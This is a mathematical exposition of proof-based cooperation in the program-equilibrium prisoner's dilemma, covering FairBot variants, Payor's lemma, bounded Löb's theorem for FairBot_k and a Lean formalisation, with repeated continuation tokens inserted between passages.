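The comparison also changes if each proof search lowers a player's score by 0.1 points, so that FairBot loses 0.1 and PrudentBot loses 0.2. CooperateBot is then the best reply to FairBot, because it gets the same 2 points without searching, so two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. But the players can choose their programs at random. If both players submit FairBot 85% of the time, CooperateBot 10% and PrudentBot 5%, each of these three programs earns 1.9 on average, while DefectBot would earn 1.2 and CUPOD 0.1, so neither player can gain by switching to any of the five programs. PrudentBot makes up for its extra search by exploiting CooperateBots, and CooperateBots lose about as much to PrudentBot as they save by not searching.

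### Why PrudentBot has to look at another match

Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can tell FairBot from CooperateBot by examining only its own match, as FairBot does. So although PrudentBot's test against DefectBot looks arbitrary, PrudentBot does need to examine some match other than its own.

Let X be a modal agent that consults only its own match. Its move against any opponent Z is given by a formula φ(Z(X)), in which Z(X) appears only inside boxes. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other.

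1. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. So PA has such a proof.
2. PA can verify this proof, and therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. So PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot make the same move against X.
4. Inside a box, we can replace a sentence with one that PA proves equivalent. So φ gives the same result for both opponents, and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

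In terms of worlds, both opponents' rows against X are T T T ... , and X has nothing else to go on.

The theorem applies, for example, to a program that tries to detect unconditional cooperators by how easily it can prove their cooperation. The program defects if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA+1 proves this and defects if PA+1 doesn't. It defects against CooperateBot, because PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot, however, cooperates only if PA proves that the program cooperates, and any such proof would have to show that PA fails to prove something. PA can't show this, so FairBot defects, and so does the program.

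Adding the program's own move to the formula doesn't help either. Barasz and colleagues show that we can eliminate it, leaving an equivalent formula about the opponent's move alone. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot must therefore examine how its opponent plays against a third program.

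## Other definitions that turn out to be the same program

FairBot examines only its own match. So do several other programs whose rules look different, and some of these are FairBot under another description. To compare them, write P for "I cooperate" and Q for "my opponent cooperates". FairBot's provability equation is then

P ↔ □Q.

Slepnev's 2010 program searches for a proof that the two players make the same move. In *AI cooperation in practice* he presents it as a formal version of a strategy that Yudkowsky had proposed: cooperate exactly when you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. With proof in place of expectation, and without Slepnev's limit on proof length, the rule is

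P ↔ □(P ↔ Q).

James Payor proposed a third rule, which became known in 2023:

P ↔ □(□P → Q).

A program with this rule cooperates if PA proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This statement can be true without one move causing the other. Against CooperateBot, for instance, it is true because CooperateBot always cooperates. In a comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Payor says he wanted to break the loop in which Alice thinks about Bob thinking about Alice. Alice assumes that whenever Bob checks whether she cooperates, the answer is yes, and she looks at what Bob would then do.

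### Testing whether a rule is FairBot's

*Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum post that sets these rules side by side, gives a short test. In Payor's rule, P appears on the right only inside a box, so by the uniqueness theorem the rule has one solution for any given Q, up to provable equivalence. We therefore only have to check that □Q is a solution. Substituting □Q for P gives

□Q ↔ □(□□Q → Q),

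and GL proves both directions.

From left to right:

1. Q → (□□Q → Q) is a tautology, because an implication holds whenever its second half does.
2. By rules 1 and 2 for the box, □Q → □(□□Q → Q).

From right to left:

1. By rule 3, □Q → □□Q. So if □□Q implies Q, then □Q implies Q as well.
2. By rules 1 and 2, □(□□Q → Q) → □(□Q → Q).
3. By Löb's theorem, □(□Q → Q) → □Q.

So □Q solves Payor's equation. P solves it too, by the program's definition, and PA therefore proves P ↔ □Q.

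For Slepnev's rule, the substitution gives □Q ↔ □(□Q ↔ Q). If PA proves Q, it also proves □Q, so it proves □Q ↔ Q. Conversely, if PA proves □Q ↔ Q, it proves □Q → Q, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q. The same test works for two more rules.

| The program cooperates if PA proves that ... | Rule | What GL has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| the opponent cooperates | P ↔ □Q | nothing |
| both make the same move | P ↔ □(P ↔ Q) | □Q ↔ □(□Q ↔ Q) |
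| both cooperate | P ↔ □(P and Q) | □Q ↔ □(□Q and Q) |
| if it cooperates, so does the opponent | P ↔ □(P → Q) | □Q ↔ □(□Q → Q) |
| if it provably cooperates, the opponent cooperates | P ↔ □(□P → Q) | □Q ↔ □(□□Q → Q) |

All five programs are unexploitable and get the same results against every modal agent. Against the Defection Rock, for example, Slepnev's rule becomes P ↔ □(not P), which has the same row of truth values as FairBot's rule against DefectBot. An opponent that reads the programs' text can still treat them differently.

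### Payor's lemma

When a program with Payor's rule plays its own copy, P and Q are the same sentence, and the rule becomes P ↔ □(□P → P). Payor's lemma shows that the copies cooperate:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x as "the group verifies that it will cooperate". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. The last column follows his reading.

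| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | rules 1 and 2 on line 1 | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | rule 1 on line 4 | It is verifiably trustworthy. |
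| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 | It cooperates. |

The proof of Löb's theorem needed rule 3, by which PA can verify its own proofs, and an extra sentence L, built with the diagonal lemma just for that proof. The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither. Self-reference is now only in the program, which still needs quining to mention its own provable cooperation.

The numbered worlds of the previous section show why this proof is shorter. Suppose P is false at some world. By Payor's rule, that world sees a lower one where □P is true and P is false. Since P is false at this second world, the same rule requires a still lower world where P is false. But □P at the second world means that P is true at every world below it, so we reach a contradiction after two steps down. With FairBot's rule, P ↔ □P, a world where P is false only leads to a lower world where P is false, and so on down to world 0, where □P is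 true and P can't be false. That argument requires the descent to end, which is what Löb's theorem adds to the other rules. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) compares the two proofs by depth and counts two worlds for Payor's rule and four for FairBot's. It treats the two as different programs, but a follow-up by the same author four months later says that the "Payorian FairBot" is just the original one.

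The lemma needs even less than rules 1 and 2. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) reads □s as "s has a probability above c", for some fixed c between 0 and 1. Rule 2 then fails. With c = 0.9, s → t and s can each have a probability of 0.92 while t has only 0.84. But line 2 requires only that if s → t is a theorem, so is □s → □t. This still holds, because t is then at least as probable as s. Löb's theorem has no such probabilistic version. As *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) points out, people can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate while thinking x improbable. The equivalence between Payor's rule and FairBot's depends on Löb's theorem, so it can't be relied on for beliefs of this kind.

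Critch's word "trustworthy" makes the lemma sound more benign than it is, because the proof doesn't require x to be good. If a group defects whenever it verifies that a verified prediction of defection would come true, then by the lemma it defects. A commenter on *Comparing Payor and Löb* calls □x → x harmful fatalism when x is bad.

### Three agents with three proof systems

Critch uses the lemma to prove that a whole group cooperates. Let A, B and C be the statements that three agents cooperate, and let E be "A and B and C". Each agent has its own proof system, which contains PA, and □_A, □_B and □_C stand for provability in these systems. □_E s means that all three systems prove s. Agent A follows the rule

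□_A(□_E E → E) → A,

and B and C follow the same rule with their own systems. Each agent therefore cooperates if its system proves "if all our systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does".

The proof takes three steps:

1. If all three systems prove □_E E → E, all three agents cooperate.
2. In symbols, this is □_E(□_E E → E) → E.
3. By Payor's lemma, with E for x and □_E for the box, everyone cooperates.

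The lemma applies because □_E obeys rules 1 and 2 whenever the three separate boxes do.

Critch describes this approach as roughly three times more efficient than earlier ones, because the proof takes about 6 lines with Payor's lemma and about 18 if we first prove Löb's theorem and then use it. The figure doesn't measure how long a program has to search. It also counts the proof of Löb's theorem itself. With that theorem already available, the earlier proof that two differently written FairBots cooperate took only four steps.

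One commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* worried that an agent might cooperate for no good reason. The statement □_E E → E is also true if there is no proof that everyone cooperates, so an agent that could prove there was no such proof would cooperate. Payor replied that this can't happen, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system never proves that any statement is unprovable in that system.

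This answer is sufficient if all three agents use PA. If each cooperates only when the condition in its rule holds, Löb's theorem makes the rule equivalent to "cooperate exactly when PA proves that everyone cooperates", and nobody can exploit such an agent. But Critch allows different systems, and a stronger system can prove that a weaker one fails to prove something. Suppose A uses PA+1, its rule assigns PA to B and C, and somebody replaces B with DefectBot. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA has no proof that everyone cooperates. The condition in A's rule then holds automatically, and A cooperates with a defector. Critch's theorem still holds, since it concerns groups in which all three follow the rule. But his description of the result as *unexploitable* group cooperation also requires that no member's system can prove the others' systems consistent.

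### A player that defects only if betrayal is possible

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) restates Payor's rule in words. Its author had followed the proof that FairBots cooperate but couldn't imagine deciding to cooperate as one of the players. If Row and Column are both FairBots, Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection, but it doesn't give Row a reason to cooperate that sounds like something a player would think.

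The new definition uses betrayal. Column betrays Row if Column defects even though there is a proof that Row cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it is possible that its opponent betrays it, where "possible" means that PA doesn't prove the contrary. In symbols, betrayal is "□P and not Q", so PA rules it out by proving □P → Q. The fair player therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves □P → Q, which is Payor's rule.

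Row can now reason as follows:

1. Column can't betray anyone without defecting against them. So if there is a proof that an opponent cooperates, there is a proof that the opponent doesn't betray.
2. A fair player that has a proof of its opponent's cooperation therefore has no betrayal to fear, and cooperates. So fair players never betray anyone.
3. Column's code shows that Column is fair. Column therefore won't betray Row, and Row cooperates.

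Column reasons in the same way about Row. The argument works even if the two programs have different text, with Row using the new definition and Column the original one, because Column is written to cooperate whenever there is a proof that Row does. We need Löb's theorem only when both players use the original definition.

Treating betrayal as something Column does is a little odd. A commenter on the post observed that betrayal has two parts, Column's defection and a proof of Row's cooperation, and that Row controls the second. Column can therefore betray Row only if Row's cooperation is provable.

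### How much of Löb's theorem remains

The post concedes that proving the two definitions of fairness equivalent still takes Löb's theorem. This is true of only one direction. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* derives FairBot's equation from Payor's rule with nothing but the three basic rules:

1. Suppose a player with Payor's rule cooperates. Then PA proves □P → Q.
2. PA can verify that proof, and it knows the player's code, so it proves P. It can verify this second proof too, so it proves □P.
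3. From □P and □P → Q, PA proves Q. So if the player cooperates, PA proves that the opponent does.
4. Conversely, if PA proves Q, it also proves □P → Q, and the player cooperates.

We need Löb's theorem to prove that every program with FairBot's equation also satisfies Payor's rule. To see why, suppose we read the box as "it is true that", which obeys the three basic rules but not Löb's theorem. FairBot's rule becomes P ↔ Q, which allows two copies to both cooperate or both defect. Payor's rule becomes P ↔ (P → Q). For two copies this is P ↔ (P → P), and since P → P is always true, both must cooperate. So the two rules are not equivalent on this reading. Against a defector, Payor's rule also becomes P ↔ not P, which has no solution, while FairBot's rule still has one.

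Payor's own view of how far he had left Löb behind has changed more than once. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), his follow-up to Critch's post, presents five constructions. One is a "loop-cutter", a program X that acts if PA proves that its action would make some statement A true:

X ↔ □(X → A).

Let A be the statement that a FairBot cooperates with its copy, so that □A → A. Let X act exactly when PA proves X → A. If X acts, PA proves both X → A and that X acts, so it proves A, and A is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves X → A, which makes X act. A is therefore true.

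The loop-cutter is Löb's auxiliary sentence in a different form. If we write L for X → A, then X is □L, so L is equivalent to □L → A, which is the definition of L in the proof of Löb's theorem. In a note added to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor said the constructions may be closer to Löb's theorem than he had thought. In a later note, he said they do seem better founded than the usual approach, but that he had no good account of why.

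### Unexploitable programs that are not FairBot

After many rules had turned out to be FairBot's, *Is there only one FairBot?* examined whether there was any alternative among the modal agents that consult only their own match, are unexploitable and cooperate with their own copies.

A commenter who worked on the question with the language model Claude answered that they are, as long as the rule has no box inside another box. This is correct. Such a rule can depend only on whether PA proves Q, whether it proves "not Q", and whether it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, an unexploitable program has to defect in two cases:

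- **PA proves "not Q".** DefectBot would exploit a program that cooperated here.
- **PA proves neither Q nor "not Q".** An opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent belongs here, and it in fact defects.

So the program can cooperate only if PA proves Q. Four rules are left, which differ in what they prescribe if PA is inconsistent. One never cooperates, and another cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, so both always defect in practice. The third is FairBot, which requires only a proof of Q. The fourth is the cautious FairBot, which also requires PA to be consistent, and its copies defect against each other.

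With nested boxes the answer is no, and the commenter gave P ↔ □□Q as an example. This is the slow FairBot from the previous section. Its copies cooperate with each other. By rule 3, □P implies □□P, which implies P by the program's code, so P follows by Löb's theorem. It is also unexploitable. If PA proves only truths, then whenever it proves □Q it also proves Q, so Q is true.

The same reasoning shows that □□Q and □Q are either both true or both false. The tests used by the slow FairBot and FairBot therefore always agree, but PA can't prove this, and PrudentBot's decision depends on what can be proved. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the slow FairBot, because if PA+1 proved that the slow FairBot defects against DefectBot, it would also prove its own consistency.

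A reply in the same thread connects this with the fact that the slow FairBot is unexploitable but PA+1 can't prove it. This doesn't distinguish the slow FairBot from the ordinary one, because PA+1 can't prove that the ordinary one is unexploitable either. The earlier opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent has the row T F F ..., so FairBot's row against it is T T F ... . At world 1, FairBot cooperates and the opponent defects, and PA+1 can't rule out world 1. The two programs differ in what PA+1 can prove about their matches against DefectBot, which are the matches PrudentBot checks.

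The commenter also mentions a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. In terms of PA, its rule is □(PA is consistent → Q), which has nested boxes. This FairBot has the same row against DefectBot as the slow FairBot, so PrudentBot defects against it too. Unlike with the slow FairBot, the actual result of its test can differ from the ordinary FairBot's. For example, it cooperates with CUPOD, which the ordinary FairBot exploits.

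Nested boxes don't produce a replacement for PrudentBot. A comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes a program that cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates if the program provably cooperates, and that the opponent defects if the program provably defects. The commenter later found that this program can't establish cooperation with FairBot, because proving that FairBot would defect in the second case requires assuming that PA is consistent. The theorem at the end of the previous section rules out every design of this kind, since no modal agent that examines only its own match can both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

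### JustBot

The slow FairBot is as safe as FairBot, but some modal agents treat it differently. JustBot has the opposite combination of properties. Barasz and colleagues define it as the program that cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

JustBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

JustBot and FairBot cooperate with X under the same condition, so PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. JustBot is simpler to write because it contains a stored copy of FairBot's code and doesn't need to refer to its own.

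No modal agent can distinguish JustBot from FairBot, because a modal agent acts on what PA can prove about its opponent's moves, and PA proves that JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot. So JustBot cooperates with a copy of itself, with FairBot and with PrudentBot, and no modal agent exploits it.

A program that reads its opponent's text can easily exploit JustBot. One such program, X, cooperates with the exact text of the FairBot that JustBot has stored and defects against everything else. PA proves that X cooperates with that FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with X. JustBot's own text is different, so X defects against it, which gives X 3 points and JustBot 0.

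A second FairBot written in another programming language would also fail X's comparison, but X could not exploit it. This FairBot would search for a proof that X cooperates with it, find none and defect. JustBot is vulnerable because it searches for a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, rather than with JustBot itself. In terms of P and Q, JustBot's rule is P ↔ □R, where R is "my opponent cooperates with FairBot". For every modal agent, R and Q are provably equivalent, but for X, R is true and Q is false.

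## Running FairBot with a limit on proof length

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in PA, of any length, that its opponent cooperates, and no program can always determine whether such a proof exists. For any program M, consider an opponent that runs M and then cooperates. If M halts, PA can prove that it does, and therefore that the opponent cooperates. If M never halts, the opponent never returns a move, so PA has no such proof, assuming it proves only true statements. FairBot therefore cooperates with this opponent exactly when M halts. A program that could always determine FairBot's move would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

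FairBot_k, which has already appeared in a few matches, considers only proofs of at most k characters:

```
FairBot_k(X):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a PA proof of "X(FairBot_k) = C":
            return C
    return D
```

Barasz and colleagues mentioned such a program in 2014 under the name FiniteFairBot. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, worked out how it plays against a copy of itself, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019. He measures proof length in characters rather than lines because a single line can be too long for any computer to store.

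FairBot_k always halts, because there are only finitely many texts of at most k characters and a computer can check each one. It never runs its opponent, so it halts even when its opponent doesn't. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable for every k if PA proves only truths.

If k is very small, FairBot_k defects against everybody. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence "X cooperates with FairBot_k" has to identify both programs. With k = 50, that sentence alone is probably too long, so FairBot_k defects even against CooperateBot and a copy of itself.

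### Why the searches don't run out

Now let k be very large, say 10¹⁰⁰, and let FairBot_k play its copy. The two programs cooperate, though it may seem, as with unlimited proofs, that each waits for the other, so that both searches reach the limit and both programs defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. At first, none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument, and neither had he. Some predicted cooperation, but only because it would be better for both programs, which is not a valid reason.

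For large k, the copies cooperate. The proof can use the fact, obvious from the code, that FairBot_k cooperates if there is a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. Stating this fact requires writing the number k, which takes only about log k digits. Raising k from a thousand to a million makes the limit a thousand times larger but adds only three digits to the number. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and for large enough k it fits within the limit. The usual guess is wrong because it assumes that a proof about FairBot_k has to follow its search step by step, which would take far more than k characters.

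The ordinary form of Löb's theorem isn't enough to show this. Here □_k p means "p has a proof of at most k characters". For any fixed k, PA proves □_k p → p for every sentence p, including false ones. For example, PA proves "if 0=1 has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then 0=1", because a proof can go through every text up to that length and verify that none of them proves 0=1. It doesn't follow that PA proves 0=1.

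PA cannot prove this implication about 0=1 for all k at once, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. It can prove the corresponding implication for FairBot_k, because the same few lines of code apply whatever k is. Critch's theorem is therefore about a statement p(k) that depends on k, and its hypothesis requires a single proof of the implication for every k.

### Löb's theorem with proof lengths

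The theorem needs a bound on the length of the proof that verifies another proof. Let E(n) be a number such that whenever a sentence has a proof of at most n characters, PA can prove, in at most E(n) characters, that such a proof exists. PA must also be able to prove this general fact about itself. The 2016 form of the bounded theorem is as follows.

Let f be a computable function that eventually outgrows E(c log k) for every constant c. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold k₀ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k₀.

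The proof system must also have a compact notation for numbers, such as binary, and allow abbreviations. In the notation S0, SS0, SSS0, writing k would take more than k symbols, so no proof about FairBot_k could fit within FairBot_k's length limit.

When FairBot_k plays against its copy, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. The proof again uses an auxiliary sentence L, but L now has its own limit r, which is lower than k, such as the square root of k. A version of the diagonal lemma that lets statements depend on k gives a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most r characters, then p(k)".

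As an invented example, let k be 10¹², so r is a million, and suppose that verifying a proof takes 100 times as many characters as the proof itself.

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most a million characters.
2. By the definition of L, a few thousand more characters turn it into a proof of "if L(k) has a proof of at most r characters, then p(k)".
3. PA can verify the proof of L(k) in at most 100 million characters.
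4. Together these give a proof of p(k) with about 101 million characters. This is less than 10¹², so FairBot_k finds the proof and cooperates, and p(k) is true.
5. PA can follow this reasoning for all large k at once. It therefore proves "if L(k) has a proof of at most r characters, then p(k)", which is L(k).
6. PA has now proved L(k) for all large k in one proof of fixed length, say 100,000 characters. To get L(k) for a particular k, we insert the digits of k. By Critch's estimate, this at most doubles the length and adds about log k characters and a constant. The result is well under a million.
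7. So L(k) does have a proof of at most r characters, and by step 5, p(k) follows.

In the unbounded proof, L and FairBot use the same box. Here L needs a lower limit, r, than FairBot, because step 4 builds the proof of p(k) from a proof of L(k), and the result is longer. But if r is too low, the proof in step 6 won't fit. This is why E must not grow too quickly. If verifying a proof of n characters took 2ⁿ characters, verifying one of 2 log₂ k characters would take k² characters, and no choice of r would work.

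### The gap in the published proof

Levine reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems for him, and that it proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine doesn't describe the gap, but he says the theorem requires "internal domination", which suggests that the gap is in step 4.

In step 4, the limit must exceed the length of the proof of p(k). PA must also prove that it does, because PA has to carry out the argument itself in step 5. The 2016 version of the theorem requires only that f in fact grows quickly enough.

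An example shows that this is too weak. Let f(k) be k if no proof of at most k characters ends in 0=1, and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, so f grows quickly enough. Let p(k) be 0=1 for every k. PA proves that if 0=1 has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then 0=1 is true, because the definition of f ensures that there is no such proof. The theorem would then give us a proof of 0=1. The theorem fails here because PA can't prove that f keeps growing, since it can't rule out a proof of 0=1, which would make f drop to 0.

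FairBot_k doesn't have this problem. Its limit is k, and PA easily proves that k outgrows log k and its powers. PA also needs to prove a suitable bound on E. Critch estimated that verification would take only a constant multiple of the original length in real theorem provers. The correction therefore narrows the general theorem, but two copies of FairBot_k still cooperate in any system for which someone can establish the bound.

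### What Lean has checked

Duclaux and colleagues establish it for PA with two extra constants for the moves, the system in which they settled FairBot_k's match against CUPOD_k. They prove that E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in n, and that the system can prove this about itself. The bound is much weaker than Critch's estimate but still sufficient, because the only proofs that need to be verified have a length that is a power of log k. This result accounts for 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their formalisation.

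They use it to derive the bounded form of Löb's theorem and to show that two FairBot_k, which they call DupocBot, cooperate. Neither result needs further assumptions about the proof system. Their version fixes the limit at k, so it has no separate function f that could cause problems. Levine cites an earlier paper by the same group, which he says proves a version of the theorem in "a bespoke proof calculus".

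Language models wrote most of the Lean code. Many of the proofs about particular matches come from an automated agent that tries again when Lean rejects a proof. The formalisation covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs. It settles 69 and shows how the results of the other nine depend on an open question about proof lengths.

A small program in Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so a model's mistake can't lead Lean to accept a false theorem. But the kernel can't detect a definition that fails to express what its author meant. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list ten definitions that a sceptical reader has to check by hand, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays.

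The Lean formalisation proves what FairBot_k's search would find without running the search, which is finite but impractically long. If proofs use 20 different symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 characters, too many for any computer to check one by one.

The formalisation also includes a bounded PrudentBot, whose matches against FairBot_k and a copy of itself are undecided. It cooperates in both if the proof-length limit is large enough for a proof that the opponent's search against DefectBot fails. Otherwise, it defects in both.

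### How large k has to be

Nobody has computed the threshold above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. The Lean proof shows that the threshold exists but doesn't give its value, and the degree-16 bound suggests that the value implied by the proof would be very large. Even if we ignore all constants, k exceeds (log₂ k)¹⁶ only when it is above about 3 × 10³². But the bound is only an upper limit on the resources needed for verification, so the copies may start to cooperate at a far smaller k.

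Levine lists this as an open problem. Given a k-symbol proof that □p implies p, how many symbols can the shortest proof of p require? He says a polynomial bound with explicit constants would show what proof length is enough for cooperation, not just that cooperation is possible. He suggests starting by writing a bounded proof search for a weak proof system, running it on two specific programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

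A programmer can avoid the problem in some matches by choosing a different rule. One rule equivalent to FairBot's is to cooperate if PA proves "if I cooperate, so does my opponent". When a program with this rule meets its exact copy, the two halves of the sentence are identical, so the sentence is a tautology. The proof limit only has to leave room for this tautology, whereas FairBot_k's limit has to leave room for the whole argument above. Rules that give the same results with unlimited proofs can therefore need very different limits. Against a copy written in another programming language, the two halves differ and this short proof no longer works. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that the rule is unexploitable for every k.

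### FairBots with different code and different limits

Two people who write FairBots independently will probably choose different limits as well as different code. Suppose one program searches proofs of up to 1,000 characters, and the other's limit is a number with 2,000 digits. The first program can't fit its opponent's text into a proof that short, so it defects.

Critch solves this by raising the limit for longer opponents. If the opponent's text has ℓ characters, the program searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where G is an increasing function. He calls a program G-fair if PA proves that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof within this limit that its opponent cooperates. He shows that for any two G-fair programs there is a threshold such that they cooperate with each other whenever both values of k exceed it, however different the two values are.

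The theorem requires G to grow quickly enough. If verification takes a constant multiple of the original length, it is enough for G(ℓ) to exceed 6ℓ², so a 1,000-character opponent adds over six million characters to the limit. With the degree-16 bound, the same calculation gives roughly 6ℓ¹⁷, or 6 × 10⁵¹ characters for this opponent. These conditions also have to be provable in PA, for the same reason as before.

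The proof applies the bounded theorem to the joint statement "for all m and n above k, the first program with limit m and the second with limit n cooperate with each other". This statement has the same role as "A and B" in the earlier proof about two differently written FairBots. The extra allowance G covers the proof length needed to insert the particular values of m and n.

A G-fair program can still be exploitable, because G-fairness sets conditions under which the program must cooperate but never requires it to defect. CooperateBot is therefore G-fair, so the theorem also covers its match against FairBot.

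Critch also describes a match in which two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Neither printed letter can influence the other, but an opponent still can't gain by printing D while a FairBot prints C. The opponent's code determines both its own move and the FairBot's before either computer prints anything.

### How an implementation fails

FairBot_k returns only C or D, without an explanation. If it returns D, the opponent may have defected, or it may have cooperated but had no proof of its cooperation within the length limit. A programmer can still learn something by running three test matches.

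| Condition of the program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| working as intended | C | D | C |
| k too small for any useful proof | D | D | D |
| k large enough only for simple proofs | C | D | D |
| proof system with a short contradiction | C | C | C |

If k is too small, the program is still safe, but it does no better than DefectBot in the matches it gets wrong. A larger k helps in principle, but a naive search soon takes too long to finish. A tournament with a time limit would then disqualify the program or assign it a default move.

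A contradiction in the proof system is more dangerous, because every sentence then has a proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* points out that if PA were inconsistent, proof-based programs such as FairBot would always cooperate, so DefectBot would get 3 points against them. FairBot_k is exposed only if the contradiction gives a proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates with it. A bug in the proof checker can have the same effect as a false axiom, and an opponent's programmer who knows about the bug can write code to exploit it.

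A false axiom that leads to no contradiction does less harm here than in the unbounded game, where the opponent that exploited a FairBot with such an axiom relied on an endless search. FairBot_k is unexploitable by opponents that halt if its proof system is consistent and contains PA.

None of the three test matches shows how FairBot_k treats an opponent whose cooperation has no short proof. Such an opponent can be a very short program. Suppose Y searches all proofs of at most k characters for one that shows Y cooperating with its current opponent. Y defects if it finds such a proof and cooperates otherwise. If the search succeeded, PA would have proved a falsehood, so the search fails and Y cooperates. Since the search fails, no proof of Y's cooperation fits within k characters, so FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while Y gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues use the same construction with the moves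 exchanged to show that a program can't always prove within its own limit that a search of that length has failed.

PA does have a longer proof that Y cooperates, which consists of checking every text in Y's search. A FairBot with a high enough limit would find this proof and cooperate.

Large neural networks are difficult for a different reason. If a network reads FairBot_k's text and returns C by a fixed calculation, PA can prove this by recording every step. But a network with a billion parameters performs about two billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it reads, so the record for a 1,000-piece text would have about two trillion entries. A shorter proof would need some general fact about how the network behaves, and nobody knows how to extract such facts from networks of this size. FairBot_k will therefore probably fail to find a proof within its limit and defect,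 even if the network reliably cooperates.

Levine suggests that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need degrees of confidence instead of a division into proved and not proved. One candidate method is logical induction, which assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical sentences and revises them as new proofs appear. The prices must be set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A program could then cooperate when the price of "my opponent cooperates" is high enough, though it would lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

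### A proof-based FairBot against a grounded one

The grounded FairBot, G, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that G and a FairBot that relies on proofs cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious because they use quite different methods.

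Let F be the FairBot with unlimited proofs.

1. By F's code, if PA proves that G cooperates with F, then F cooperates with G.
2. By G's code, if F cooperates with G, then G cooperates with F. G either cooperates outright or copies F's cooperation.
3. PA can verify both facts. So it proves that if "G cooperates with F" is provable, then G cooperates with F.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that G cooperates with F. F finds the proof and cooperates, and so does G.

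The proof in PA has to cover a program that makes random choices, so Oesterheld gives G an endless list of random bits as an extra input. For ε = 1/8, G cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0. The proof then has two cases, lists that begin with three zeros and lists that don't, and G cooperates in both.

With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the pair is a Nash equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/2, the same limit as for two grounded FairBots. Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 raise the limit to 2/3, because they make mutual cooperation worth more compared with what a defector can expect from G.

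Oesterheld leaves aside the limit on proof length, but the argument should still work with one. Let p(k) be "G cooperates with FairBot_k". Steps 1 to 3 work for all k at once, so by the bounded theorem the two programs cooperate when k is large enough. There is no regress, because FairBot_k never runs G, and at worst G waits for one complete proof search. If k is too small, FairBot_k defects, and G usually does the same.

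PrudentBot needs a small change before it can cooperate with G. It normally requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but G cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot. Oesterheld instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and G then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects and G cooperates one time in ten, so on average PrudentBot gets 1.2 and G gets 0.9.

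If F instead uses the rule "cooperate if PA proves that if I cooperate, so does my opponent", step 2 alone provides the proof. F then cooperates with G, and showing this doesn't require Löb's theorem.

### Language models that read each other's code

Since late 2025, researchers have been trying language models instead of proof searches for reading code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* represents each agent's strategy as source code, because one neural network can't usefully take another's parameters as input. There are millions of parameters, and different sets of them can produce the same behaviour. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes a program that does well against it, and then revises that program based on scores from the game and tests of whether the code runs.

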